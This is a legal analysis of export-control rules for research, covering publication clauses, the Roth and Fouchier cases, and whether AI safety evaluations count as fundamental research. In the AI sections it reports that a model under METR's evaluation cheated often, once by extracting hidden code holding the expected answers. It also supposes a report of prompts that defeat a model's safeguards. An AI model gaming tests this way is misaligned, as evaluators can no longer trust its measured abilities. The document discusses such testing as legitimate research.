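### A thesis, a company paper and a notebook

The old questions and answers include a case about a doctoral thesis whose author wanted to send a copy to a colleague overseas. The subject was on the control list for every country except Canada, and the thesis had not been published for general distribution, but the university that awarded the degree had a copy. If that copy was in the open library stacks with a catalogue entry, the thesis was publicly available and the author needed no licence. If it was in a department cupboard, the author had to show that the research had been fundamental, get a licence, or find a licence exception.

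The answer would probably be the same today, and BIS confirmed in 2016 that it considers university libraries open to the public. The second argument should usually succeed as well. A doctoral student at an American university who has accepted no restrictions is doing fundamental research, so she can discuss the work with foreign colleagues before her thesis is in a library.

A company paper is less straightforward, because the company's researchers usually can't publish without permission. Suppose a chip designer's staff discover a better way to cool processors, and the company's lawyers and managers approve a paper on it six months later. If managers could have stopped the paper for commercial reasons, the cooling method was subject to the EAR during those six months. An American engineer who explained it to a colleague on a work visa in that time was making a deemed export, though the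 technology may not have needed a licence. Once the paper is approved, the researchers are free to publish, and the technology in it qualifies under section 734.8. When the paper comes out, section 734.7 covers the technology too, so the exclusion makes a difference only between approval and publication. Approval covers only what is in the paper, so test data and design files that the company keeps to itself remain subject to the EAR.

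A brief check for patentable inventions does not remove the exclusion, and neither does a sponsor's check that the paper won't reveal confidential information the sponsor gave the researchers. Before 2016, the rule allowing sponsors' checks expressly covered a company reviewing its own employees' work. The current text mentions only "a sponsor of research", which may or may not include an employer. BIS said it was consolidating the old rules without changing their scope, which suggests that an employer still counts. A company could avoid the question by promising its researchers at the start that they may publish whatever they find.

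The EAR exclusion can cover an unpublished laboratory notebook, because it applies to technology in any form. If a university researcher is free to publish what she has written down, her notes are covered, including the record of a failed experiment that no journal would want. The University of South Florida likewise advises its staff that the EAR exclude the results of fundamental research whether or not they are published. Section 734.7 would not cover her notes, because the public can't read them.

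Individual pages can still be controlled. If she copied a supplier's confidential settings into the notebook, those settings are not results of her research. If she and the university decide to keep one recipe as a trade secret, that recipe becomes subject to the EAR. And if the work falls under the ITAR, showing an unpublished notebook to a foreign colleague is riskier, because the ITAR includes fundamental research in its definition of the public domain, and that definition begins with information "which is published and which is generally accessible or available to the public".

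## How accepting a publication restriction removes the exclusion

A researcher loses the exclusion when she accepts a condition that lets someone else stop her from publishing. She usually loses it when her university signs the contract, even if the sponsor never blocks a paper.

Section 734.8(b) protects results only to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them, and a sponsor's veto over publication removes that freedom. Any technology or software in the results is then subject to the EAR, though it may not need a licence.

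A sponsor's right to veto publication removes the exclusion even if the sponsor has approved every paper for ten years. Under University of California guidance, research also fails to qualify if the sponsor's review will include deciding whether to withhold results. A rule based on what the sponsor eventually did would be useless in the laboratory, because a researcher has to decide how to answer a foreign student's question before anyone knows whether the sponsor will object to the paper.

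### Reviews that preserve the exclusion

Sponsors often want to read a paper before it comes out. BIS lists three kinds of review that leave the exclusion in place:

- a review solely to protect patent rights, if it delays publication only temporarily;
- a sponsor's review solely to check that the paper does not accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor gave the researchers;
- a federal agency's or federal research centre's review of work by its own scientists and engineers, under any appropriate system it has devised.

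The regulation sets no maximum number of days for a patent review. In *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research*, Florida International University warns its researchers that a requirement to hold a paper "pending review" counts as a restriction. So does a review that lasts longer than the sponsor reasonably needs to find its own data.

The sponsor's check for confidential information covers the sponsor's own secrets, not the researchers' findings. If a battery company finds its secret electrolyte recipe in a draft, it can have the recipe taken out. But if the researchers discover that the battery catches fire, that finding belongs to them, and a right to remove it would be a publication restriction. AI developers' agreements with outside evaluators raise the same problem.

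The third kind of review is the most permissive, because an agency's system can include the power to refuse publication. But a professor with a grant from that agency can't rely on it, because she isn't an agency employee.

Some contracts let the sponsor comment or object but leave the decision to publish to the university. Section 734.8 doesn't mention this arrangement. The exclusion should still apply, because the researchers can publish even if the sponsor objects. *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), a survey report by COGR and the Association of American Universities, says that many universities dislike these clauses anyway, because they fear they could lose future funding if they ignore an objection.

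### Terms that remove it

For research funded by the US government, Note 3 to paragraph (b) gives examples of "specific national security controls" that remove the exclusion while they last. These include a government review with the right to withhold permission to publish, and limits on showing unpublished results to people who are not US citizens or letting them take part in the research.

These restrictions on people can be indirect. COGR and AAU describe a Defense Department fellowship for unclassified basic research whose holders had to obtain a secret-level security clearance, which is nearly impossible for a foreign national to get. Two universities concluded that the clearance requirement could disqualify the research from the exclusion.

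The rule is less clear when a private sponsor insists on an all-American team but lets the team publish everything. The examples in Note 3 cover only controls that the government imposes. Universities tend not to rely on this distinction. FIU treats a citizenship restriction from any sponsor as disqualifying, and so does the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*.

A clause about ownership may also restrict publication. In one contract that COGR and AAU describe, NASA expected a university to hand over ownership of the software that was the main product of the research. The university could still have published a paper, but without the copyright it could not have released the software. The associations thought the university might lose the exclusion as a result.

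A researcher can also accept a restriction outside the contract. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* uses the term "side deal" for a private agreement in which an investigator lets the sponsor approve publications or keep foreign nationals off the project. UTC also counts confidentiality and intellectual property agreements between a lead researcher and a sponsor as side deals if they restrict the release of findings. Section 734.8 refers to restrictions that "researchers" accept, so a professor could lose the exclusion by accepting a restriction in an email, even if the contract reviewed by the university's export office contains none.

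FIU tells its researchers that even unofficial publication restrictions can remove the exclusion. A professor who makes a vague, informal promise to a sponsor not to publish is arguably still legally free to do so. But to use that defence, she would have to tell investigators that her promise had never bound her.

University guidance isn't law, however, and can be wrong. Oregon State University also tells researchers that software never qualifies for the exclusion, although BIS expressly included software in the 2016 rule.

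### Why a reminder of the law is harmless

Many contracts require the university to obey export laws. Under Note 3, a general reference to those laws is not a specific national security control, and neither is a reminder that the government may classify information. These clauses give the sponsor no new power over a researcher's paper, because the researcher already had to obey export law and the government could already classify information within its authority.

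It can be hard to tell whether a contract clause restricts research or only reminds the university of existing law. COGR and AAU reproduce a subcontract clause that requires the university to comply with all export laws, not to transfer any controlled item to foreign persons without authorisation, and to tell the main contractor if anything it delivers is restricted. A lawyer could read most of this as a reminder, but the clause does not acknowledge that the research is fundamental, and it leaves the university to work out whether anything is controlled.

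In another case, a university had been working under a company's subcontract for a year when the company announced that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted every publication to carry a notice that it might contain export-controlled information. The university and another subcontractor protested because their contracts had no such requirement and they considered their work fundamental research. The dispute was unresolved when the associations published their report.

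### How the exclusion can return

Technology that has lost the exclusion qualifies again under Note 1 to paragraph (b) once all restrictions on its publication have expired or the parties have removed them. The note does not require the researcher to apply to BIS or wait for a ruling. But the word "once" suggests that the change is not retroactive. A later waiver probably would not excuse a researcher who showed listed technology to a foreign colleague without a required licence during the restricted period.

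For government-funded research, Note 3 requires researchers to have satisfied all the national security controls and to be free to publish without restriction. The older rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Government-sponsored research covered by contract controls* (2010), appeared more flexible because it let researchers export results in any way consistent with the controls they had agreed to. If a contract restricted sharing only with nationals of certain other countries, a researcher could apparently discuss the results with a Canadian before the government cleared them for publication. BIS said in 2016 that it was keeping the substance of the old section, so it may not have meant to remove this option, but the current wording gives researchers less support for such a conversation.

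Under Note 2, research voluntarily submitted to the US government for prepublication review counts as intended for publication when the researchers release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. The note doesn't make clear what status the research has during the review, which matters when an intelligence agency asks to see a paper.

### One contract with four publication clauses

Suppose an American mining company pays a university to develop a better gravity meter, and an Indian graduate student on a student visa wants to join the project. Assume that the technology for making the meter is on the Commerce Control List, that releasing it to an Indian national requires a licence, and that no licence exception applies. The publication clause in the university's contract with the company then determines what she may do.

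1. **The company may read each paper for 30 days to look for patentable inventions and its own confidential information.** The exclusion applies. The student can work on the new design and discuss unpublished results without a licence. She may still need one to see controlled drawings that the company supplied in confidence.
2. **The company has 60 days to comment, and the university makes the final decision.** The exclusion probably still applies, so the student can work without a licence. A cautious university might ask for wording that expressly preserves its right to publish over the company's objections.
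3. **The university must obtain the company's written consent, which the company may not unreasonably refuse.** The exclusion does not apply, because even a reasonable refusal would stop publication. The student needs a licence before anyone reveals the listed technology to her. If the company later consents to a paper, she can see only the technology in that paper without one.
4. **The university may publish nothing for two years, after which it may publish everything.** The exclusion does not apply during those two years, and the student needs a licence. When the embargo ends, Note 1 restores the exclusion for results that the university has not decided to keep secret, and she can join without one.

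Now suppose the company wants a better bathroom scale, and no entry on the control list covers the technology. The student could ordinarily work without a licence whichever of the four clauses the contract contained, because even if the company could veto publication, the technology would only be EAR99. The university might still refuse the contract under its own policy on open research.

### The Pentagon's disclosure clause

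The best-known publication restriction in American university contracts is clause 252.204-7000 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's contracting rules. Under DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a contractor may not release unclassified information about any part of the contract, or any related programme, to anyone outside its organisation. There are three exceptions:

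- The contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government, has approved the release in writing.
- The information was already in the public domain.
- The information comes from a project that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research and that involves no "covered defense information".

The contractor must request approval at least ten business days before the planned release, but the clause sets no deadline for the officer to answer. The contractor must also put a similar requirement in its subcontracts, and subcontractors must send their requests through the main contractor. A professor whose university is a subcontractor to an aerospace company may therefore need to request the Pentagon's approval through that company before giving a talk.

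The clause does not mention foreign nationals, and a foreign student at the university is arguably inside the contractor's organisation, so the clause itself might allow the professor to show her the data. But the officer's power to refuse publication removes the exclusion, so the deemed export rule applies to that disclosure, and the professor may need a licence from BIS.

The Department of Defense (2013) amended the clause to address fundamental research. A written determination under the third exception exempts the results from the approval requirement, so the clause no longer prevents the exclusion from applying. Getting this determination before signing is much safer, since the clause requires the officer to settle the scope of the project with the contractor and the researchers.

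"Covered defense information" can prevent such a determination. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, defines the term in its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* to include controlled technical information with a military or space application. The term covers information the contractor develops for the contract as well as information the Pentagon provides, so a university can't avoid the problem simply by refusing sensitive files.

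The University of Texas at El Paso's *Federal Clauses that May be Problematic* warns that many defence agencies include the disclosure clause in their standard contract text. The Department of War has also been rewriting its contracting rules. Its *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* lists a replacement, dated 3 February 2026, for Part 204, which governs the use of this clause. Researchers should therefore check the wording in their own contracts, which may differ from the 2016 text.

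### How common such clauses are

The best numbers are old. COGR and AAU chose 20 research universities, with a mix of public and private institutions from different regions and several strong engineering schools. The universities reported troublesome clauses in federal awards, and in subcontracts paid for with federal money, over about six months in 2003–04. The same 20 did so again in the second half of 2007, and COGR and AAU compared the results:

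| Type of clause | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---:|---:|
| DFARS 252.204-7000 | 47 | 44 |
| Other publication restrictions | 58 | 47 |
| Limits on foreign nationals | 29 | 26 |
| Export control clauses | No separate count | 26 |
| Other limits on access or dissemination | 4 | 37 |
| **Total** | **138** | **180** |

Nearly all the growth in the total came from export control clauses and other limits on access, while reports of publication restrictions fell slightly. The associations thought that officials and companies were writing more explicit terms, but also that universities had become better at spotting them and that the second survey had a better reporting form.

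About two-thirds of the 2007 clauses came from the Defense Department, directly or through another organisation. Of the 44 disclosure clauses, 37 reached universities through companies. A company may be used to letting the Pentagon control what it releases, and can pass the same terms to a university without considering whether the university's part of the work is fundamental research.

By late May 2008, universities had negotiated different language in 84 cases, accepted the original clause in 38 and rejected the award in 16, with 42 unresolved. Reaching agreement took 67 days on average. The 11 cases in which a university accepted the disclosure clause unchanged all involved three universities that had secure facilities and policies allowing restricted work.

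We can't calculate from these figures what share of research contracts restrict publication, because the associations did not report how many awards the universities received in total. A single award could produce several entries, and 30 of the 180 entries came from proposals. The counts ranged from 33 at the University of Maryland to none at Texas A&M, and universities often labeled similar clauses differently. COGR and AAU were also campaigning against these restrictions, though that doesn't make their counts wrong.

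AAU reported that the survey had helped prompt the Pentagon's June 2008 memorandum against restricting fundamental research. The disclosure clause also changed in 2013, so the 2007 figures may not reflect today's contracts well.

### The prosecution of John Reece Roth

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing research data with his graduate students. In the mid-2000s a Knoxville company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, had an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators for military drones. These devices ionise the air over a wing to help control the aircraft. Roth worked on the project through the university, and the data were subject to the ITAR.

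One of Roth's research assistants, Xin Dai, was Chinese. Roth and Daniel Sherman, a physicist at the company, planned to keep Dai on uncontrolled work while an American student handled the controlled data, but the separation broke down. Prosecutors also accused Roth of giving an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, access to controlled material. The university's export control officer had warned Roth about the restrictions, but in 2006 Roth took project documents on a lecture trip to China.

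Sherman pleaded guilty to conspiracy and Roth went to trial. In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defence articles or services without a licence. In July 2009 a judge sentenced Roth, then 71, to four years in prison.

On appeal, Roth argued that the project's data were not defence articles and that the jury should have been required to find that he knew the material was on the Munitions List. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected both arguments and upheld the convictions. It held that prosecutors had to prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the material was on the list. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Roth began his sentence in 2012.

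Roth's case shows that a professor can commit an export crime without sending anything abroad. It is a poor guide to what happens to someone who only agrees to a publication restriction, because Roth's project involved military data on a control list and the jury found that he had broken the law wilfully.

At the time of Roth's trial, each arms export count carried a maximum of 10 years in prison. A wilful violation of either the EAR or the ITAR can now bring up to 20 years and a $1 million criminal fine. Civil penalties do not require proof of wilfulness. Under figures set in January 2025, BIS can impose up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For most ITAR violations, the State Department's limit is $1,271,078 or twice the value. Separate releases can count as separate violations, so a few months of laboratory meetings could lead to large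 total fines. BIS can also deny a person or institution export privileges, which could stop a laboratory from sending even unlisted equipment to a partner abroad.

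## The exemption for basic scientific research outside the United States

European export rules exempt "basic scientific research", but only if it aims at fundamental knowledge rather than a practical goal. The American exclusion depends mainly on whether the researchers are free to publish. A researcher in Europe whose work has a practical aim may therefore need a licence to send her results to an American journal, even if she is free to publish them.

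The European wording comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries, including the United States and the UK, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use technology to control. Each member applies the controls through its own laws, so the details can differ. The EU's Regulation 2021/821 defines basic scientific research as experimental or theoretical work done "principally to acquire new knowledge" about the fundamental principles behind phenomena or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The definition doesn't mention publication, so in principle research could qualify even under a secrecy agreement, and an intention to publish wouldn't be enough to qualify.

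### How the EU and the UK apply the exemption

EU researchers need the exemption only for technology on the EU's control list, which covers information only if it is responsible for reaching a listed level of performance. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's non-binding guidance for research organisations, gives the example of chips that convert analogue signals to digital ones. The list covers chips with a resolution of at least 16 bits and a rate above 65 million samples a second. A paper that explains how to reach that speed but not that resolution needs no licence.

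The Commission suggests using technology readiness levels to judge whether listed technology comes from basic research. NASA developed this scale, which runs from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system that works in actual use. Results from levels 1 and 2 generally qualify, those from levels 3 and 4 need a case-by-case assessment, and those from higher levels do not qualify. Industry funding is a warning sign that the research may not be basic, particularly if the sponsor can review papers before release or has exclusive use of the results for a time. Publication restrictions therefore matter in Europe too, but as evidence of the research's purpose.

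The EU exemption covers technology but not software, while the American exclusion can cover both. A team in Paris that writes a paper and a program would have to assess them separately.

Software and technology in the public domain are also exempt. The owner may charge a fee or require registration, so long as anyone can pay or register, but may not decide case by case who gets access. An intention to publish is not enough to qualify for the exemption, whereas under the EAR submitting a manuscript for publication is enough. The European Commission warns that releasing listed technology without a licence could itself break the law, even though other researchers may use it freely once it is released.

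British guidance describes a narrower exemption. *Export controls applying to academic research*, the government's advice to universities, limits it to work done "solely" to add to human knowledge, with no specific short-term practical aim and no specific technical problem to solve. A readiness level of about 1 to 3 suggests that research qualifies, as does a plan to produce only a journal article. A researcher could object that the dual-use regulation Britain inherited from the EU uses the softer word "principally", but the guidance reflects the view of the officials who issue the licences.

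The UK government also tells researchers that they need a licence to send controlled work abroad for peer review, because the work isn't public until it is published. The basic research exemption doesn't apply if there are concerns about who will receive the technology or how they will use it. A breach can lead to ten years in prison. Unlike American law, British law has no deemed exports, so a scientist in London can explain controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same room without an export licence.

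Universities may add their own conditions. The University of Warwick's *Activities Subject to Export Control* limits the exemption to early-stage research with no links to industry and no collaborator who claims the intellectual property or restricts publication. A Warwick researcher therefore has to meet something like the American test as well as the British one.

### Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper

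The best-known dispute over the exemption began in September 2011, when Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the work. Fouchier submitted a paper to the American journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, submitted a similar one to *Nature*.

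That December, an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals leave out some of the methods. It reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, though a third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government then intervened. As the political scientist Koos van der Bruggen (2015) explained in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, Dutch officials thought an export licence was the only instrument they had.

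Ministers set out their reasoning on 19 April in a letter to the lower house of parliament, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012). EU law required a licence to export the virus or detailed information on developing or producing it. The manuscript contained such information, so Fouchier needed a licence before submitting it to *Science*. The ministers applied the same rule to another paper he had written with Kawaoka and a British scientist. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, calls this the first time a European government had required an export permit before a scientist could submit a manuscript to an international journal.

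Fouchier considered this censorship and thought about submitting the paper without permission. He had not wanted to apply because that would set a precedent, according to GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012). But exporting without a licence was punishable by up to six years in prison or a €78,000 fine, so he applied under protest on 24 April. Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible, granted the licence three days later. In his letter to parliament, Bleker (2012) cited the American board's advice and the US government's decision to follow it. *Science* published the paper in June.

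The medical centre still wanted a ruling that Fouchier had never needed a licence. Its lawyers argued that his methods were in the public domain because they were already well known, and that the work was basic research because the team had only wanted to understand how the virus might spread. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of Noord-Holland rejected both arguments. Enemark reports that the judges thought they should read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation prioritised preventing the spread of weapons. They found that the study went beyond published methods, and saw the journal's willingness to publish it as a sign that the work was new. They also held that making the virus airborne was a practical goal. The judges reasoned that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their research was basic, because that would compromise states' duty under a UN Security Council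 resolution to counter the spread of biological weapons.

The court had a good point about the public domain, but its reasoning makes that exemption almost useless for new discoveries, since journals rarely publish findings that are already widely known. Its view of basic research is harder to defend. The judges treated what the team set out to make as the purpose of the research, rather than what the team hoped to learn by making it, yet many experiments in basic science require making something first.

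Fouchier's descriptions of his research did not help his case. In an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), van der Bruggen recalled that Fouchier called the work fundamental in the licence dispute but elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Scientists who need grants often have to promise practical benefits, and a licensing authority can cite those promises as evidence that the research is not basic.

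Fouchier told CIDRAP (*Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, 2013) that the regulation applied across the EU, so hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens would need permits. He did not expect the ruling to affect his plans for H7N9, another dangerous bird flu virus, because H7N9 was not on the list.

The medical centre appealed. In mid-2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the district court's ruling without considering whether the research was basic. It held that the district court should not have ruled on the merits, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, and so had suffered no harm for a court to remedy. The Dutch government nevertheless believed the litigation had vindicated its approach. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that most people still thought a licence was necessary, and that a scientist who disagreed should go to court before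 applying for one. The 2013 judgment is therefore a useful guide to how a European court might reason, but not a binding precedent.

The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed an advisory committee that could tell scientists early on whether they would need a permit. The government decided that scientists could ask its existing biosecurity office instead (Erasmus Magazine, *No advisory committee for ‘dangerous’ research*). Other EU countries may handle such research differently. Van 't Hoog (2016), in *Improving Biosecurity*, found that Denmark and the Netherlands had different philosophies and practices for regulating dual-use research.

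Fouchier would probably have faced fewer obstacles in the United States. Kimberly Orr, a biologist at BIS, wrote in response to the H5N1 controversy that most published fundamental research in the life sciences needs no export licence (Orr, in *How not to "run afowl" of deemed export regulations*). The American advisory board could recommend changes to his paper, but under the EAR a practical goal would not by itself have disqualified his research from the exclusion.

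### A report by the UK AI Security Institute

Suppose the UK AI Security Institute tests an unreleased American model and finds prompts that reliably get it to write working attacks on computer networks. The Institute's report contains the prompts and explains why they work. Assume that some of the report is listed technology, though many evaluation findings are not, and that the licensing rules apply to the Institute, a government body, as they would to a university.

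The report would probably fail the British test for basic research. The Institute had a practical aim, which was to find out whether a particular product's safeguards worked so that the developer could repair them and the government could judge the risk. The weakness is also a specific technical problem, and a model that is almost ready for release is well above readiness level 3.

The Institute could reply that it was gathering new knowledge of "observable facts", which the definition includes. Fouchier's lawyers made a similar argument, that his team was only trying to understand a danger, and it did not persuade the district court. The Institute would have a weaker case than he did, because the main reason to test a product's safeguards is to find out whether they need fixing.

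The exemption might cover a different project. If the scientists trained small experimental models to learn why some training methods produce weaker safeguards, and planned only to publish a paper, they could plausibly call the work basic research. They would be wise not to promise in their funding proposal that the work would fix a particular company's model.

An American team could get the opposite result for each project, depending on its agreement with the developer:

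| Report | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that defeat one model's safeguards; testers free to publish | Exempt, if the testing counts as research | Probably not exempt | Probably not exempt |
| Why a training method weakens safeguards in general; developer can veto publication | Not exempt | Possibly exempt | Possibly exempt, though the veto counts against it |

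### What this means for joint testing

If the Institute tests the model together with an American university that is free to publish its results, the university could email them to London without a licence, but the Institute might need one to send its own results back. The Institute could even need a licence to warn the developer in San Francisco about the weakness, since that email is also an export.

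A paper written with foreign partners can still need an export licence. The Dutch ministers required one for Fouchier's paper with American-based and British co-authors, just as they did for his own. A joint test with a partner in Rotterdam could involve Dutch, British and American rules, and an exemption from one country's rules would not exempt the partners from the others. The UK government tells researchers to check the export rules in their partner's country before agreeing to collaborate.

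If the developer can veto publication, any technology the American team sends to London is subject to the EAR. The Institute may then have to consider the nationalities of its staff before sharing it, even though British export law would not require that.

The partners can apply for licences before testing begins, and a general authorisation may already cover some exports. Enemark proposes a permit that would let scientists send sensitive results to named recipients when the government is unsure whether full publication is safe. This would suit an evaluator who urgently needs to warn a developer and a partner institute. But if the European permit required the American team to agree not to publish the findings more widely, the team could lose the US exclusion by accepting it.

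## Whether testing an AI model counts as fundamental research

Neither BIS nor any court appears to have addressed whether an AI safety evaluation can be fundamental research, so evaluators have to apply section 734.8 themselves. They have a good argument that most of their work is research of a kind ordinarily published. They often have more trouble showing that they are free to publish it, because developers that give early access to a model tend to keep control over what evaluators publish.

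### Research or product testing

An official could argue that evaluating an AI model is "product utilization", which the White House distinguished from fundamental research in NSDD-189. An AI model is a product, and an evaluator learns about it by using it. The EAR definition of fundamental research omits the phrase, but BIS meant that definition to have the same scope as the one in NSDD-189.

Evaluators can reply that they publish a lot. METR's *Updates* lists eight evaluations, reviews and red-teaming exercises (attempts to defeat a system's defences) between March and early November 2026. Developers also publish their own tests, as in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. University groups publish both results and the tools for producing them, as with HAL, a Princeton leaderboard for AI agents. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports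 that HAL showed that changing the software around a model changed both its score and its costs on the same test.

Other researchers can also learn from many of these results how to test models. OpenAI's playbook cites a UK AI Security Institute test of simulated cyberattacks, in which performance rose by up to 59% when the budget of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) increased from 10 million to 100 million. Anyone who measures hacking ability needs to know about this effect, whichever model they are testing.

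A June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how unsettled the methods are. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. The model cheated unusually often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust. Working out how to measure a model's abilities when the result depends so heavily on how cheating is counted is research in any ordinary sense.

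But METR also used the evaluation to judge whether the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, and concluded that it had not. That is a question about a particular product. Developers use such tests to decide what to release, and Anthropic wrote that testing had informed its deployment of Claude Opus 4.5. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists confirming developers' own assessments as one of the main functions of outside testing, which makes such testing sound rather like an audit. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for the institute's work with developers: informing governments and helping the companies secure their systems.

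An official could also question whether evaluators ordinarily publish their results. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. When it was called the AI Safety Institute, it said it aimed to publish only "a select portion" of its results and kept the details of its methods confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that lets only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model's capabilities or which company made it. METR eventually publishes much of its methodology and many of its tasks, but outsiders see only part of what it learns before a release.

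The argument that evaluation is research is still the stronger one. Clinical trials help regulators decide whether a company may sell a drug, and researchers routinely publish the results. Nothing in section 734.8 disqualifies research because somebody will use it to make a decision. The word "ordinarily" also seems to refer to a kind of research, and no field publishes every result.

That argument won't cover everything an evaluator does. If a developer repairs a filter and pays someone to confirm that it now blocks 50 known prompts, the work is hard to describe as research that people ordinarily publish. METR's three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring is a closer case. The vulnerabilities it found were in one company's security system, but METR published a report on them. A university group has an advantage in close cases, since BIS starts by presuming that university research is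 fundamental.

### What access agreements allow

Evaluators have the most freedom when they test a model that is already public. OpenAI told the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, in its 2025 survey of AI companies (*Indicator Survey Responses*), that people who independently test its released models may publish without its approval. But evaluators often want to test a model before its release. Of the 15 model evaluation reports listed on METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 came from partnerships with developers. METR produced the other three, which covered Chinese models, with no company involvement.

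OpenAI's terms for testing before release are much stricter. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, which require evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything. The contracts define OpenAI's confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models and any work product that the evaluator "created or discovered" by using them. OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but under this definition the evaluator's findings are confidential. The approval requirement therefore takes the testing outside the fundamental research exclusion.

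METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol also required approval, in this case from OpenAI's communications and legal team. METR had an informal understanding that the team would look only for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. An export official would probably give that right more weight than the informal understanding, so any technology in those conclusions was probably subject to the EAR until OpenAI approved the report. METR said it could freely publish the parts that relied only on information that had since become public, and those parts should qualify for the exclusion.

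In early 2026, Anthropic had a similar power over METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). According to the review, Anthropic's editorial control was mainly for removing sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if any was removed. METR rephrased one minor point as a result. Because the review process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto the whole publication. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

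METR got better terms for a larger project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies had no right to approve the public report and received a draft one week ahead as a courtesy. But they could withdraw silently before approving the release of any of their non-public information, and they could redact or anonymise any non-public information "pertaining to them". That wording covers more than the documents the companies supplied. If METR discovered a weakness in Google's internal model, that would be METR's finding but also non-public information about Google. METR probably wasn't free to publish such findings until the company agreed.

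Some restrictions are temporary. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that one of its arrangements lets evaluators publish without approval once the model is released. As with any other embargo, technology from the evaluation would be subject to the EAR until then and could qualify for the exclusion afterwards. Under one of OpenAI's published excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, so an evaluator might still have to argue about whether a particular finding is a trade secret.

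Less is known about the American government's testing agreements, whose publication terms do not appear to be public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's standards institute, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CIO Dive reports that the new agreements cover testing before and after release.

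CAISI's scientists have an advantage under export law. Because they work for a federal agency, the agency's own review of their papers does not end the fundamental research exclusion. A developer's veto over the papers would be harder to defend as part of the agency's review system. The UK institute cannot use this provision.

The published terms have these probable effects, assuming that the evaluation counts as research:

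| Term | Example | Effect on the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The one-week courtesy draft in METR's four-company project | Keeps it |
| Check for secrets the developer supplied | The redaction-only review that METR wants, if limited to supplied secrets | Keeps it, though a developer that pays nothing may not be a "sponsor" |
| Delay until release | One of Zhipu AI's arrangements | Removes it until release |
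| Power to redact any non-public information about the developer | METR's four-company project | Removes it for findings the developer could redact |
| Right to approve publication | OpenAI's contracts; Anthropic's veto over METR's review | Removes it for whatever the developer could block |
| Limit on the team's nationality | None in these published terms | Removes it if the US government imposes the limit on research it funds; unclear if only a developer does |

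### Whether a developer that pays nothing is a sponsor

The EAR allow "a sponsor of research" to check for confidential information, but they do not define "sponsor". METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to models and free tokens. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline.

An official could argue that a sponsor funds research, and that a developer supplying only access is more like a company that opens its archives to a historian. Oddly, an evaluator who refused money to protect her independence could then lose the exclusion over a routine check that would not have affected it if she had taken the money.

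Access to a model can probably count as sponsorship too. An unreleased model can't be bought, and a long evaluation can use a large number of tokens. The pre-2016 rule gives this view some support, since BIS let "the company" check for proprietary information it had provided to the researchers and didn't mention payment. But "the company" may have meant the researchers' employer.

An evaluator may not need to show that the developer is a sponsor. If the developer can remove only the secrets it supplied, the evaluator is still free to publish everything she discovered, which is what the general test in section 734.8 requires. Neither BIS nor a court appears to have settled the question, so the parties' agreement should call the developer a sponsor and describe the access as its contribution. The label wouldn't bind BIS, but it would show how both sides understood the arrangement.

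### Reviews for dangerous content

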